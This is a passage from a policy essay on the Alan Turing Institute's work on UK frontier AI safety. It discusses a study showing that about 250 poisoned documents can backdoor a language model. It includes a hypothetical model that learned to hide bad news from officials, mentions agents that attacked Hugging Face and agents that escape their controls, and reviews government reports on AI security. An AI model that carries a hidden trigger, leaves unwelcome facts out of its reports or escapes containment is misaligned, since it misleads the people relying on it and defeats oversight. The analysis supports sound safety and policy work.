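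Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, two of the study's Turing authors, wrote that it would be "relatively easy" for an attacker to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles, according to The Independent. The attacker would still have to get the articles past Wikipedia's editors and into a developer's training data, and Anthropic argued that getting access to the data had always been attackers' main difficulty. The study is best read as showing that developers can no longer assume a model is safer because it was trained on more data.

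### What the Turing's researchers did

Six of the study's 13 authors came from the Turing. Ed Chapman, one of four core contributors, worked with Xander Davies of AISI to design and run the experiments that led to the main hypothesis. Hicks was a senior adviser. Mavroudis, Burak Hasircioglu, Ezzeldin Shereen and Carlos Mougan worked on the design and analysis, and ran experiments that appear in the appendices.

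Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the main experiment on the 72 models with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of AISI did most of the work on Pythia and on fine-tuning. The Turing's staff helped come up with the central idea, and other people ran the largest tests of it. This is a sensible way for a public institute to work on expensive models, and much cheaper than building the British GPT-3 that its critics thought it should have built.

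The team trained and tested the Pythia models on Baskerville, a supercomputer at the University of Birmingham that EPSRC and UKRI had paid for, and also used Isambard-AI in Bristol. The research councils' general spending on computers therefore also supported, perhaps unintentionally, work on frontier safety that their own AI programmes had largely left out.

### Two ministries and a missing paragraph

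Poisoning is a security problem, and its connection to alignment is not obvious. Security researchers usually assume there is an attacker and try to keep that person out or limit the damage, while alignment researchers study failures that can happen without one.

Suppose two foreign ministries use language models to summarise reports from their embassies. A hostile state has poisoned the first ministry's model, so its summaries leave out any mention of a certain port. The second ministry's model learned to leave out bad news without any attack, because its developers trained it on ratings from busy officials, who preferred cheerful summaries. Officials in both ministries are missing important information, and ordinary tests could easily fail to reveal the omissions.

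Guarding the training data more carefully would help the first ministry but not the second. A tool that could detect hidden behaviour inside a model might help both, so backdoor studies can interest alignment researchers. Anthropic's team for the poisoning study came from its Alignment Science group, and AISI's came from its Safeguards team.

The comparison is limited because researchers who plant a backdoor know the phrase that triggers it and can check whether a new detection method finds it, while nobody in the second ministry knows what to look for. A detector that found every planted backdoor might still miss a fault that a model had picked up by itself.

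Alignment also depends on security in more practical ways. A thief can retrain a stolen, well-behaved model to behave badly, and the people who run a misaligned model need strong barriers to contain it. Isolating the agents that attacked Hugging Face should have been ordinary security work, but the threat came from inside.

Governments increasingly link alignment with security. A February 2026 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes alignment as "crucial for the security of advanced AI systems". A month later, *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the American defence think tank CNAS, examined alignment as a national security problem. The Turing can therefore still work on alignment as it moves towards security, though it could easily spend all its time on threats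 from attackers.

### A laboratory for AI security

The Turing has a more formal connection to AISI through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, announced LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference in London on 25 November 2024. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) listed the Turing and AISI among LASR's partners, along with GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

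Horton's *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (2024) lists four organisations outside government that were to deliver the work: the Turing, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, an innovation company. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* puts the university in charge in its headline, but the text says only that it would play "a lead role" in collaboration with the Turing and the government.

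The government provided an initial £8.22 million and hoped that companies would add to it, which ADS's *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* calls a "catalytic" model. An equal split of the government's money would give each of the four delivery partners about £2 million, a useful grant for a research group but small compared with the £27 million in AISI's Alignment Project.

LASR's stated purpose is broad enough to include frontier safety. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* gives the lab's mission as reducing "risks to and from AI", which would cover both poisoned models and agents that escape their controls, as well as improving the country's skills and its standing in AI governance. But McFadden launched LASR with a speech about cyberwar and an "AI arms race", according to LASR (2024). Most of its government partners work on defence,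 intelligence or foreign affairs, so they are likely to be more interested in hostile states than in loss of control.

The Turing's inclusion in LASR is good evidence that the government considered it a suitable partner for AI security, a year after leaving it out of the taskforce's early partnerships. It is weaker evidence that the Turing worked on frontier safety, because the launch announcement names it as a partner but does not show what its researchers later studied.

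### CETaS and the question of hysteria

The Turing also advises the government on frontier risk, mainly through CETaS. In December 2023, six weeks after AISI's launch, CETaS published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a study based partly on interviews with more than 50 experts. In it, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) argued that AI which produces text, images and sound mostly increases the speed and scale of existing dangers, such as fraud and disinformation, and seldom creates new ones. They thought recognising this should "dampen unwarranted hysteria".

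The distinction helps a police force decide which team should handle AI-written scams, but it is much less useful for judging how serious a danger is. If one in a million people who want to poison a reservoir knows how, and a chatbot raises this to one in a thousand, the danger would be a thousand times greater even though it is not new.

Janjeva and colleagues were sceptical that chatbots would give unskilled people much help with weapons, because getting from a chatbot's answer to a lethal material required a large technical leap. This was a reasonable judgement about the chatbots of 2023, but it hardly addressed skilled people and needed regular checking as models improved. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes an "extraordinary pace of development". It draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities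 in chemistry and biology.

CETaS did return to the question. In *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast the points at which AI would make malicious code, radicalisation or attack planning much more dangerous. They considered both what the technology could do and whether malicious people were ready to use it. This is better than asking whether a risk is new, because it gives officials something to watch for.

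The strongest part of the 2023 study was its advice on agents, which few members of the public had used at the time. It recommended that the security services keep a person involved in an agent's decisions, record everything the agent did and write down the worst thing it could do. It also recommended that the government rule out some uses in advance, so that no system could take irreversible action without human approval. These precautions still look sensible after the attack on Hugging Face.

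Janjeva and colleagues warned that agents might produce "misaligned outcomes", which came closer to the concerns of frontier safety than the Turing's evidence to the Lords had three months earlier. But they treated this largely as a problem of unreliable language models. Alignment researchers also worry about agents that pursue the wrong aim very reliably.

CETaS also advised the new AISI to study how people and organisations use a model as well as what the model can do, and to create a central register where officials could look up the details of each system. It warned that Britain needed far more computing power, data and staff to lead in this field. CETaS was therefore engaging with frontier safety in 2023, but as an adviser that thought some of the alarm was excessive.

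### More than scale

On 30 April 2026, CETaS argued in a new report that future AI breakthroughs were unlikely to come from scale alone, according to Horton (2026) in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*. CETaS identified 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs, different training methods and new kinds of hardware, and expected most progress to come from combining them.

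Similar arguments had been circulating for more than a year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites growing evidence that pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, "may be hitting a wall". Developers were turning to "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, claimed support from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman as betting that someone would find a new design as big an improvement as the transformer had been.

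Progress in frontier AI did not slow in 2026, though CETaS could be read as predicting a pause. CNAS wrote in March that the pace of improvement showed "no sign of slowing", and AISI gave a similar assessment in its November letter to the prime minister.

CETaS expected AI to keep improving through post-training (the training that follows pre-training), tool use and better design of whole systems. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* also argues that a plateau in pre-training would not stop AI from improving, because developers can improve models in later stages. The events of 2026 are consistent with that view, but also with the view that scale still matters enormously, because developers can use more computing power in the later stages too.

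This makes the claim about "scale alone" hard to test. No leading developer relies on scale alone, so almost any breakthrough would be consistent with the claim. It would be more useful to know how much of an improvement came from extra computing power and how much from a new idea. People who agree with CETaS could still disagree widely about that.

Digital Catapult's *The UK at the AI frontier*, a report produced with Innovate UK, suggests that a shift towards smaller, specialised models could help Britain compete. CETaS was more cautious and expected access to large-scale computing to remain one of the main differences between nations. Its caution seems justified. If a department's computers can answer 30,000 questions a day with a model that replies immediately, they can answer only 1,000 with a better model of the same size that has to work through 30 times as much text for each answer.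 A country might therefore train or copy a good reasoning model but lack the computing power to run it for everyone who needs it.

CETaS also identified the automation of AI research as a key factor, because it would let developers pursue many more ideas at once. AISI gave the prime minister a similar warning seven months later. But AISI had already been testing models on simplified AI research tasks, as its December 2025 report showed, so CETaS was not telling it anything new. CETaS is probably more useful to officials who do not test models themselves and need an explanation of what the technology might mean for defence or the economy.

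Its recommendations covered both safety and competition. It proposed a permanent group to assess AI for national security, secure places to test advanced systems, and safer ways for AI companies to share information with the government. These could all help people working on frontier safety, though ministers would have to decide how the new group differed from AISI. CETaS also wanted the country to adopt AI faster and warned that it might otherwise lose its strategic advantage. In 2023, CETaS had warned that fear of "falling behind" could push countries into risky uses of AI. The two positions are compatible if the government is careful about which uses it speeds up, but CETaS's emphasis had changed in the same direction as the Turing's own priorities.

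### An institute or a few people

The Turing's other links with the safety community are mostly slight. It was one of 19 civil society organisations that reviewed the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI. AISI supplied most of the report's secretariat. The Turing is also listed as a reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Reviewing a long report takes expertise, but it can take one person only a few days.

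The Turing won one of AISI's systemic safety grants. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists UKRI and ARIA among the backers of the Alignment Project, but not the Turing. Its absence is unsurprising because it has little money to give away.

Some of the links are personal. Bertie Vidgen, who had led the Turing's online safety team, commented on a draft of CETaS's 2023 study. Anna Gausen co-wrote that study. *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper* (2024), a student news item from Safe and Trusted AI, the doctoral centre at King's and Imperial, announced her work. AISI's December 2025 report credits a contributor of the same name. If she is the same person, she moved from a council-funded doctorate through the Turing's policy work to the government's testing body, which is the kind of career the country needs more of. There seems to be no public scheme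 that lends Turing staff to AISI, and no joint paper with an independent safety group such as METR like the one with Anthropic.

CETaS's work on frontier risk also depends heavily on one researcher, Ardi Janjeva. He was an author of the 2023 study and the 2024 briefing, and spoke for CETaS about the April 2026 report. He and two colleagues also wrote its forecast for 2026 in *CETaS Outlook*, in which they expected AI to become more autonomous and more embedded in the physical world (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026). They based the forecast partly on quarterly meetings with government and industry. Someone else could continue those meetings, but would need time to learn the subject.

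The Turing is involved in security research as an institution, but its role in most other parts of frontier safety depends on individual researchers. It would still be a LASR partner if Hicks and Chapman resigned, and it has said it wants more partnerships in AI security. By contrast, its six authors on one paper are a little over 1 per cent of the 440 people it employed in late 2024. They helped produce a study that developers should read, but they are too few to guarantee another unless the Turing gives them a permanent team and a budget to keep working with AISI.
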